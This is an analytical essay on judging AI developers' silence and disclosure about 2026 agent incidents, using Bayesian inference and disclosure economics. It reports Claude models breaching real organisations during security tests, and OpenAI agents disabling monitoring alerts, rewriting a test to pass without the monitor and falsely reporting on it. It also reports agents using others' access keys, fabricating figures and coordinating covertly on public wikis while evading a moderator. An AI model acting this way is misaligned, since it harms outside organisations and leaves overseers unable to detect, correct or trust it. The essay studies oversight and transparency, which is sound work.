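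Anthropic's three breaches became public much faster. They happened during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude models in four runs attacked a company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

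The earliest of these intrusions date from April 2026. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and found all three by the next day in a review of 141,006 test runs. It told the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. For about three months, neither the victims nor Anthropic could have reported the intrusions because they didn't know about them, and without Anthropic's review the intrusions might never have become known.

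KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that on 9 September the company disclosed another intrusion by an early version of Claude, which its review had missed. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, describes it as a fourth case of unauthorised access to other people's systems. If the company's account is accurate, anyone who took its silence about a fourth case in August as concealment would have been wrong, because the review had not found it.

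Meta, Google and OpenAI have disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The Indian Express wrote in September that Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported incidents months after they happened. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a configuration error and said that his company solved it "during the same day where everything happened". That fits Anthropic's account only if he meant the day of the discovery, because Claude had been reaching the internet since April. Lahav's 11,000-word blog post in August did not explain what went wrong.

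OpenAI's reports show shorter delays before publication in October than in September. It published six cases on 16 September, and Financial Express gives discovery dates between 25 May and 9 August for five of them. In one case, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a Californian county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures, and made some up. OpenAI had previously waited until it had several such cases to publish together, which would delay publication even if nobody wanted to hide anything.

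OpenAI published two more reports on 20 October, which Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) describes. On 3 October a researcher had told a coding agent not to send any messages, meaning that it should not leak data. The agent and its helper took this to include the monitoring system's alerts and turned them off. Three days later another agent removed the monitoring from some code it was moving, and a test that had checked that the monitor was present now checked that it was absent. When someone asked whether the monitoring was still there, the agent replied that it had not deleted the running monitor, which OpenAI classes as a false statement. OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. It named no affected outsiders and said that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).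 If the count starts at detection, both reports met OpenAI's target of twelve business days for cases that need a minor investigation.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* supplies the table's disclosure date for the Hugging Face case. It reports OpenAI's statement that it went public "the very next day". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) supplies the date for the German wiki, which OpenAI's agents had been editing since May. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* is the source for the RubyGems case, an intrusion into a repository of software packages.

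| Event | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Delay after the developer knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of OpenAI's messaging systems, early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 | About 15 months | The New York Times |
| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 6–7 days | Anthropic |
| Fourth breach in Anthropic's tests | After the July review | 9 September 2026 | Under seven weeks | Anthropic |
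| Meta's and Google's incidents in tests by Irregular | Bloomberg gives no date | In the six months to November 2026 | Unknown | Meta and Google |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | 1 day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German wiki, from May 2026 | Weeks before the public, according to Reuters | 4 September 2026 | Weeks | Outside researchers |
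| RubyGems intrusion, 2026 | CNA gives no date | By mid-September 2026 | Unknown | Third parties |
| Five of OpenAI's six September cases | 25 May (three cases), 9 July, 9 August 2026 | 16 September 2026 | 114, 69 and 38 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents disabling monitoring | 3 and 6 October 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 17 and 14 days | OpenAI |

Most of the dates in the second column are the companies' own statements, and a company that wants to look prompt has a reason to give a discovery date later than the true one.

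### Why the record understates the delays

Every delay in the table except the 2023 breach's is under four months, partly because the other events are so recent. A table compiled in 2026 cannot include an incident from May 2026 that takes three years to come out.

This can distort the average badly. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate for a year, each has the same chance of exposure every month, and the true average delay is 24 months. At the end of the year, only about 21 per cent of them have been exposed, and an outsider who averages the delays in those cases would get 3.7 months instead of 24. The error disappears only as the incidents age, so old cases such as the 2023 breach are a better guide to long delays than recent ones, although a single old case is weak evidence.

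The incidents in the table are not independent, and several became public within a few months of each other for connected reasons. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and the same supplier was involved in tests at four companies. In a year with fewer disclosures, the same intrusions might have stayed in unread transcripts.

We can roughly estimate how much the developer contributes to d by looking at who revealed each event. Someone other than OpenAI was first to publish four of the events in the table: the 2023 breach, the attack on Hugging Face, the wiki and RubyGems. If OpenAI usually published its incidents promptly, it should often have described them before outsiders did, but in these four cases it had not. However, four cases is a small sample, and OpenAI did not yet know of its part in the Hugging Face attack when the victim announced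 it. Reporters also have little reason to investigate something a company has already published, so this count makes the company look more secretive than it is.

CNA reports that OpenAI said its six September reports did not cover all of its known or ongoing cases. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of these were not public. For a minor incident inside a company's own systems, then, d is probably close to zero, and silence is almost no evidence that the incident did not happen. For an intrusion that seriously damages an organisation with good security staff, d should be far higher, because the victim can disclose it even if the developer does not.

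Outsiders can find less evidence of managers' decisions than of intrusions. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. It announced this on 20 July, after adding safeguards and restoring limited access. Before the announcement, outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's silence whether it had paused access.

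A developer that says nothing publicly may also have reported an incident to the authorities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of 5 and 15 days for reporting certain serious incidents to officials. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that these deadlines do not cover an event like the one on the wiki. An outsider should therefore ask whether a company told a regulator before accusing it of telling nobody, though the answer may be confidential.

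### When a company chooses what to reveal

The formula for silence assumes that a company with nothing to report says nothing, but a company with a clean record may want to advertise it. Let e be the probability that a company that has looked and found no incident announces this. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − d) / (1 − e), so it is more suspicious when companies with good news tend to announce it. For example, if d is 0.2 and e is 0.5, silence raises an even chance of an incident to about 62 per cent.

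Economists have studied how far this reasoning can go. Two papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, model a seller that knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost. The seller may stay silent but may not lie, and buyers know all this.

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 0.5, so sellers above 0.5 would gain by proving their quality. Once they do, the silent sellers average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing. Sceptical buyers thus force everyone else to disclose without any law, and they may treat silence as an admission of the lowest quality.

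If this applied to AI safety tests, a developer that published no result would be admitting a terrible one. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why that conclusion may be wrong. A firm sometimes has no information to disclose and cannot prove that it has none, so a firm with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test.

Applied to a safety test, Dye's model works as follows. Quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer knows its own result with probability q. If it knows the result, it publishes when the result is above some threshold t and otherwise stays silent. Silent developers are therefore a mixture:

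- A share 1 − q of all developers have no result, and their average quality is 0.5.
- A share qt have a result below the threshold, and their average quality is t/2.

Readers who understand this assign a silent developer the average quality of the mixture. A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so that average has to equal t:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

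Rearranging gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

The share of developers that stay silent is √(1 − q), and the share of silent developers that are holding back a result is 1 − √(1 − q).

| Chance that a developer has a result (q) | Threshold (t) | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers holding back a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
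| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Silence means different things depending on q, the probability that the developer knows its result. At q = 0.5, a developer with a very bad result of 0.1 benefits from saying nothing, because readers rate it at 0.41. At q = 0.9, they rate it at 0.24 and can be fairly confident that it is holding something back. A law that made every developer run a given test would push q towards 1, and most of those that still published nothing would then be holding back bad results.

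Cases like Anthropic's fourth incident, which the company had not found, keep silence ambiguous. But q is fixed in Dye's model, and a real developer can influence it. Anthropic had the transcripts of 141,006 test runs and did not search them for escapes onto the internet until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was avoiding bad news, but a company that wanted to could leave its transcripts unread and then truthfully say that it knew of no incidents. A developer's statement that it knows of no incidents is therefore worth little unless the developer also describes how it looked for them.

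Other assumptions of these models also fit AI companies badly. The first is that readers know what information is missing. Car buyers know that a car has a fuel consumption figure, but outsiders may not know that an internal AI model exists or which tests its developer ran on it. If they don't, they cannot conclude anything from a missing result.

The models also assume that anything a firm discloses can be checked. But a developer's incident report consists largely of the developer's own statements. Even if every sentence in it is true, the developer may have run ten tests and published only the best three. Readers who do not know about the other seven will assume the three are the whole record.

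Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost of publishing to the model. If that cost is c, on the same scale as quality, a firm publishes only when its quality minus c exceeds the quality readers assume silent firms have. That assumed quality is t/2, where t is the threshold below which firms stay silent, so t equals 2c. At a cost of 0.1 the worst 20 per cent of firms stay silent, and at 0.2 the worst 40 per cent do. Developers' security concerns and fear of lawsuits are costs of this kind. If they are genuine, readers should think less badly of silence, but developers can exaggerate them and outsiders can rarely measure them.

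A harder problem is that readers may disagree about what counts as good news. Everyone prefers a higher quality score, but a developer that reports twenty incidents may simply watch its models more closely than one that reports none. If customers and legislators compare the raw numbers, publishing puts the careful developer at a disadvantage to a careless one that keeps quiet. The sceptical pressure that Grossman and Milgrom describe then discourages disclosure instead of encouraging it.

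Finally, the company has to lose something by staying silent. In the economic models, buyers pay less when a seller says nothing. Most chatbot users, however, do not know whether the developer has published anything about its internal models, and they pay the same subscription either way. Investors and regulators might penalize silence, but they can also ask in private, and the public may never learn the answers.

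### Whether readers are sceptical enough

All of these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either show it to a receiver or leave the report blank. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more the closer the guess was, and the sender earned more the higher it was.

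In theory, this game should unravel as Grossman's and Milgrom's markets do. A sender with a 5 shows it, so a blank report means 4 or less, which gives a sender with a 4 a reason to show it, and so on down the scale. A fully sceptical receiver would therefore guess 1 when the report was blank. A receiver who drew no conclusion from the blank would guess 3, the average of the five numbers. If senders hid every 1 and 2 and showed the rest, the best guess would be 1.5.

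The senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about blank reports, so senders had good reason to withhold low numbers. A sender with a 2, for example, gains from a blank report whenever the receiver guesses higher than 2.

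Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. People who read an AI developer's publications rarely get such feedback either, because they seldom find out what was left out. News of the 2023 breach took more than a year to reach them, and they cannot learn from incidents that never become public. But the receivers in the laboratory knew that the sender had a number, whereas an AI developer may have nothing to report. A reader who assumed the worst about every silence would therefore be too suspicious in a situation like Dye's, where many silent firms have no result.

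Cinema audiences seem to make the same mistake with real money. Films that studios release without first showing them to critics tend to be worse than average. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30 per cent higher takings at the American box office. Some viewers apparently did not ask why there were no reviews. However, studios may withhold the films whose audiences ignore critics anyway, which would explain part of the difference.

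An article on VoxEU, an economics policy website, recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence". For AI developers, they could do this by publishing a fixed list of questions about internal models and recording which companies have answered each one. Readers would then at least know what was missing, and a developer without a result could say so and explain why.

### Suspicion must be able to fall

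More scepticism is not always better, because it can turn into suspicion that nothing can reduce. Someone may treat a developer's silence as proof of concealment, and then treat its disclosures as proof too, on the grounds that it must be distracting people from something worse. This is the mistake of someone who would hold it against Larkspur whether or not a search of its logs found the command. The probability of concealment before the developer acts must equal the average of its probability after silence and after openness, weighted by how likely each response is:

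P(concealment) = P(silence) × P(concealment | silence) + P(openness) × P(concealment | openness)

An average lies between its parts, so if silence raises the probability of guilt, openness must lower it.

How much a company's response to a request for its logs should change the probability of guilt depends on how common that response is among guilty and innocent companies. The university is about to ask Larkspur for its logs, and gives a 57 per cent chance that Larkspur's agent overwrote its archive. Suppose that a guilty company would refuse 90 per cent of the time, and that an innocent one would refuse 60 per cent of the time, on its lawyers' advice. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability to 67 per cent. If Larkspur agrees instead, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, and the probability falls to 25 per cent before anyone has read the logs. Agreement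 changes the probability more because it is rarer, while most companies would refuse whether or not they were guilty.

Some court rules let a judge draw an adverse inference when a party fails to produce evidence it controls. An outsider who draws the same inference from a developer's refusal needs to estimate how often innocent companies refuse to release such evidence. The more good reasons they have for refusing, the weaker the inference.

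The rule applies to each claim separately. When OpenAI published its six cases in September, readers could be nearly certain that those events had happened, and they may have gained new reasons to worry about its models. Both effects are consistent with the view that OpenAI's earlier silence was suspicious. But anyone who counted that silence as evidence that OpenAI conceals misalignment incidents has to count the reports as some evidence that it does not. They can treat the reports as weak evidence, because OpenAI published them twelve days after outside researchers exposed the wiki, and a company with worse things to hide might have done the same under that pressure.

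People can easily adjust such estimates afterwards so that any response confirms what they already believed. The university can guard against this by writing down, before it sends its request, how much a refusal would raise its estimate and how much each kind of answer would lower it. If it cannot think of any answer from Larkspur that would lower the estimate, it should not count a refusal as evidence against the company.

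## Traces left outside the company: the German wiki case

Outsiders can sometimes investigate without asking the developer for anything. In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of messages on DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. Researchers could study both the messages and the server's records of who had visited because OpenAI controlled neither.

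### What happened on the wiki

DseWiki was almost abandoned, with about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives a timeline whose main dates come from the researchers' report. On 11 May, agents made some test edits on a practice page elsewhere, and on 24 May they began posting lists of links on DseWiki. A moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

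Computers with addresses associated with OpenAI visited the wiki in June, according to *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (The Indian Express, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the edits stopped abruptly after such visits. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found out what the agents were doing and shut them down.

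The agents seem to have been answering timed research questions. 24 Chasa's *„ОупънЕйАй“ призна за злоупотреби на нейни агенти с германски сайт*, which relays the German news agency DPA, gives the researchers' explanation. The questions came in several rounds, with much less time from the second round on, and some agents received questions that others had already answered. The agents therefore used the wiki to share answers and warn each other what might come next. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the setting as probably a test of hacking ability, which would have made some rule-breaking less surprising. But Willison and later Reuters reports describe research tasks.

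Four researchers found the messages in late August: Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The attack on Hugging Face had prompted them to look for other agents on the open internet. They showed their report to Reuters before publishing it on 4 September, the day after OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, added claims from unnamed people about what OpenAI had known.

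Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed on X that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". It said the incident resembled misalignment it had already reported, and promised a reporting framework, which it published on 16 September. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived.

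Published counts of the agents' activity differ. Seetharaman and Satter give more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE roughly 17,000 posts, and ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* about 18,000. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) rounded the number up to "nearly 20,000" in a letter to OpenAI. These figures are compatible, since "more than 15,000" includes 18,000 and the total depends on whether one counts every saved change or only those that clearly came from an agent. The reported durations are also compatible. Ars Technica's six weeks run approximately from 24 May to 2 July, and Nolan's "roughly two months" fits better if the count starts with the test edits on 11 May.

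### How much each trace proves

Before OpenAI confirmed anything, outsiders had to work out from the traces whose agents these were. Suppose that in late August a researcher put the odds that OpenAI itself was running them at 1 to 9, because several other developers and many customers also run agents on the web. The probabilities that follow are invented to show the method.

About half of the agents' usernames, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. But a prankster might choose such a name, and so might an agent that a customer runs on OpenAI's public model. If such names appear in 50 per cent of cases where OpenAI is running the agents and in 10 per cent of other cases, the likelihood ratio is 5.

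Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other organisations. If 60 per cent of OpenAI's agents and 20 per cent of other people's would come from Azure addresses, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of the agents being OpenAI's.

The agents' sudden stop after the visits is much stronger evidence. Hardly anyone read DseWiki, so it would be an odd coincidence if somebody at OpenAI looked at it just before someone else's agents stopped. If this sequence has a 30 per cent probability when the agents are OpenAI's and a 0.5 per cent probability when they are not, the likelihood ratio is 60.

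That figure assumes that the visitors were people and that they came before the edits stopped. OpenAI also runs software that visits websites automatically, and a visit from that software would prove very little. Seetharaman and Satter mention repeated visits by OpenAI employees "after the episode", while Nolan and The Indian Express place visits before the edits stopped. Both accounts can be right if employees kept coming back. But if they came only afterwards, they may have been curious about agents that were using their company's name.

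### Traces that depend on each other

Multiplying the three likelihood ratios gives 5 × 3 × 60 = 900, which would turn odds of 1 to 9 into 100 to 1, a probability of 99 per cent. But multiplying them is only correct if the traces are independent under each explanation, and here they are not.

Consider a customer who runs OpenAI's public model on machines rented from Azure. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, so this customer's agents could easily both mention OpenAI in their names and have Azure addresses. If OpenAI's staff heard about agents using the company's name, they would be more likely to visit the wiki, and they could stop the agents by closing the customer's account. So if the agents belong to a customer, the names make the other two traces less surprising. The correct rule is:

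ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B given A

Suppose that 40 per cent of other people's agents with OpenAI-style names come from Azure, rather than 20 per cent, and that for those that do, the probability of visits followed by a stop is 2 per cent, rather than 0.5 per cent. The probabilities for OpenAI's own agents stay the same.

| Trace | Ratio by itself | Ratio given the traces above it |
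|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-style names | 5 | 5 |
| Azure addresses | 3 | 1.5 |
| Visits followed by a stop | 60 | 15 |
| All three | 900 | 112.5 |

The odds are now 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93 per cent. The researcher should still think the agents were probably OpenAI's, but the chance of being wrong has risen from 1 per cent to 7 per cent.

The mistake gets worse when one source produces many traces. Ars Technica counts 3,700 distinct names that the agents gave themselves. Ten OpenAI-style names are little stronger evidence than one, because a prankster who can invent one can invent ten. Someone who treated just those ten as independent evidence, with a ratio of 5 each, would get a combined ratio of nearly ten million.

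The same four researchers also handled all the evidence. If they had misread the server logs, they could have been wrong about both the Azure addresses and the visits. They reduced this risk by publishing their data, which Willison turned into a searchable database.

OpenAI's confirmation then largely settled whose agents these were, because companies very rarely claim responsibility for someone else's misconduct. If OpenAI was 1,000 times more likely to confirm this if it was true than if it was false, then odds of 12.5 to 1 that the agents were OpenAI's become 12,500 to 1. But OpenAI confirmed it only after the researchers had published the traces.

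### From the event to the alleged resistance

The wiki's edit history shows that automated writers filled the site with messages, but people still disagree about how serious this was. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, called the agents' attempts to tamper with the site a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Satter and Seetharaman later wrote in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the agents' behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. Keeping quiet about spam is less serious than keeping quiet about a hack, so anyone who accuses OpenAI of hiding the incident should say which they mean.

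OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were responsible but, according to 24 Chasa, did not comment on the details of what they did. The researchers' account of the timed rounds, for example, is still an inference from the messages.

The traces also bear on whether OpenAI knew. The names and addresses are as useless here as the notes file was in the Larkspur example, but the visits are better evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there was a 60 per cent chance of seeing visits followed by a stop if someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki by the end of June, and a 6 per cent chance if nobody did, since automated software could have visited the site before the test ended on schedule. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the probability that someone knew from 50 per cent to 91 per cent. The burst of edits in July is slight evidence against this, since somebody who knew about the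 problem would probably have tried to prevent more edits. If knowledge made the burst half as likely, the probability falls to 83 per cent.

OpenAI has admitted withholding the incident, so traces aren't needed to prove that, but the wiki contains no evidence of why it did so. Two unnamed people told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had kept the incident "under wraps" while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. If they are right, OpenAI chose to stay silent, but its purpose is still unclear, because overworked executives might postpone an announcement without meaning to deceive anyone.

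The most serious allegation has the least support from outside evidence. Four unnamed people said that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. A spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." This contradicts the allegation about the legal advisers if it means that they opposed investigating the incident itself. In that statement, the spokesperson did not deny that people outside the legal team resisted, that someone opposed widening an investigation already under way, or that officials knew about the wiki and kept quiet.

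Retellings have made the allegation stronger. Nolan writes that unnamed OpenAI employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Seetharaman and Satter cite "people familiar with the matter", who need not be employees, and describe resistance to a wider investigation, not pressure to keep quiet. Executives who told staff to keep quiet would have been coordinating a concealment, whereas a lawyer might object to a wider investigation because of its cost or the legal risk of creating new documents.

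### When OpenAI knew

The visits suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew in June. On 4 September, the two unnamed people said officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which would more naturally mean July or August. Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman wrote that the company had kept the activity quiet "for months". OpenAI has not resolved the difference. Nolan notes that OpenAI did not say in its statement on X what it had known or when, and insider.gr's *OpenAI*, which relays Reuters, adds that the company did not immediately answer questions about this.

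These accounts may all be true of different people. An engineer could have noticed odd traffic in June, stopped the agents and recorded the incident as one fault among many. Senior officials might have heard of it only in August, when the Hugging Face attack led them to look for similar cases. The company would then have had some knowledge from June, but its senior officials could not have decided to keep quiet until August.

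Before publication, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company could not assess the researchers' findings, but also that the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. OpenAI must therefore have known something about the activity by then, though it may have looked into it only after Reuters called. The claim about the report is fair, since OpenAI states in its technical report on Hugging Face that it focuses on the lessons of that incident. But this does not explain why OpenAI did not mention the wiki somewhere else.

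In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks, and why it did not disclose the incidents if it knew about them by June. Both complaints can be fair, because the first concerns the time before anyone at OpenAI noticed the messages and the second concerns the time after. Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to provide the date on which it learned that its agents might be using other sites.

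### The footnote in OpenAI's reply to Congress

OpenAI had an opportunity to describe the wiki incident before the researchers did. On 10 August, Greg Casar and 28 other members of Congress sent the company 23 questions about the Hugging Face attack and the conduct of OpenAI's agents. Three of the questions are closely related to the wiki incident (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

One question was how often the models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. OpenAI could have left the wiki out of its answer because it had allowed these agents to read the web, though not to post there. Another question was about incidents that had affected other companies in similar ways, and OpenAI could have left the wiki out of that answer too, because a hobbyists' wiki is not a company. But a third question was how many times in the past year an internally deployed model or agent had acted outside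 its authorised boundary, including in training and evaluation, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. A complete answer to that question should have included the wiki.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, four days before the researchers published. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) calls the reply a partial answer and notes that OpenAI did not provide the logs the members had requested. Casar (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", and complains that OpenAI declined to describe or count them. He also says OpenAI did not answer the question about authorised boundaries.

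The footnote could refer to the wiki, since the dates match. It could also refer to events on OpenAI's own internal systems. OpenAI had published a timeline of those events, in which agents first left each other a message on 12 May and gained unintended internet access on 26 May. Casar cites the footnote under the question about internet access, which fits those events better than the wiki. OpenAI may have meant both.

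After the wiki story broke, Representative Pat Ryan, who had signed the August letter, wrote on X that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and Casar asked whether it knew of other similar cases. If the footnote is about the wiki, OpenAI did tell Congress that something had happened, but too vaguely for anyone to find the site. In that case, Ryan would be right that OpenAI refused to give details, but wrong if he meant that it had acknowledged nothing. If the footnote is only about the internal events, the reply omitted the wiki, either because the people who wrote it did not know about it or because they decided to leave it out.

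An unanswered question is weak evidence. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, reports that Anthropic did not answer the question about authorised boundaries either.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The answer depends on when OpenAI sent its report to the European Commission. If it did so before 31 August, it had informed a regulator about an incident that it did not clearly describe to Congress. If it did so after 4 September, it told the regulator only what newspapers had already printed.

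### Whether anyone would hide something already public

Willison was sceptical that OpenAI had tried to cover up the incident, and asked why it would attempt this when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that OpenAI planned to keep the incident secret forever. Its staff would have known that they could not delete other people's web pages or stop researchers from searching them.

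But a public page can go unnoticed. The agents' messages were on DseWiki for about three months before the researchers found them. A moderator saw some within ten days but treated them as spam, and nobody publicly connected them with OpenAI until September. By then moderators had deleted many of the pages, and the researchers had to rebuild them from the edit history.

Silence can also be sensible if discovery is unlikely. Suppose a company would lose 10 units of reputation by announcing an incident and 25 by being caught hiding it. Silence has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of discovery is below 40 per cent. Staff who thought that hardly anyone would read an abandoned German wiki might have put the chance much lower. Even a delay can help a company that is dealing with another scandal or preparing to launch a model, as OpenAI was in August.

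OpenAI may also not have known how many traces there were. On 9 September it said it was still reviewing agent activity more broadly. Someone who thought the agents had used one or two obscure sites would have expected a much smaller risk of exposure than Willison did after reading the report.

His objection should therefore make a deliberate plan somewhat less likely, and OpenAI's explanation, that it saw the incident as one more case of familiar misbehaviour, a little more believable. But it does not make it likely that OpenAI was quietly putting things right with the people affected. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that the company had not contacted him, although DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

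### The other sites

Within hours of the report's publication, other people began to find similar messages elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. All those they spoke to put the number of additional sites above ten. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every site.

Many of the sites were as obscure as DseWiki, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008, the personal pages of two Polish tech workers and some wikis about games. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents made nearly 30 edits on the chemistry wiki and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. The agents also used other people's access keys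 to retrieve public crime figures from an FBI database. The researchers stressed that the agents had not broken into any private FBI system.

Investigators usually linked a site to DseWiki by finding identical strings of text, similar usernames or the same obscure questions. A long identical string is strong evidence that two messages came from the same group of agents if it dates from before 4 September, after which anyone could copy it from the researchers' published data. But a match connects a site only to DseWiki, so the site's connection to OpenAI still depends on the evidence from DseWiki. Twenty such sites are therefore good evidence of how widely the agents posted, but they don't independently confirm who ran the agents.

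Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* gives further reasons for caution. Volunteers called Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but most finds were only a few posts, many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company. Axios' claim that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki is too narrow, because the company's statement mentioned "several internet sites", though it did not name the others. When Satter and Seetharaman asked how many there were, OpenAI said only that it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face".

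### Estimating what nobody has found

When several people search separately for the same kind of thing, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how much they have all missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

Suppose that team A finds n₁ sites, team B finds n₂, and m sites are on both lists. If B's list is a fair sample of all the sites, A should have found the same share of all sites as it found of B's list, which is m / n₂. If N is the total number of sites, then n₁ / N = m / n₂, so:

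N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, team A finds 12 sites and team B finds 15, including 9 that team A also found. The estimated total is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20. The teams have found 18 different sites, so about two remain undiscovered. If they had shared only 3 sites, the estimate would be 60, with 36 undiscovered. A smaller overlap suggests that more sites remain undiscovered.

The formula assumes that appearing on one list does not make a site more or less likely to appear on the other. The search for the agents' messages broke this assumption in several ways. For example, many investigators started from the text on DseWiki and looked for the same strings and names. Suppose the agents used 40 sites but left recognisable strings on only 15 of them. Two teams searching for those strings might find 12 and 10 sites, with 8 in common. The formula would then give a total of 15, missing the 25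 sites without recognisable strings.

Sites with thousands of messages are also easier to find than sites with three, so both teams will tend to find the same large ones, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. The same thing happens if one team reads the other's list before it starts, and three of the six investigators whose findings Reuters reviewed had posted them on social media.

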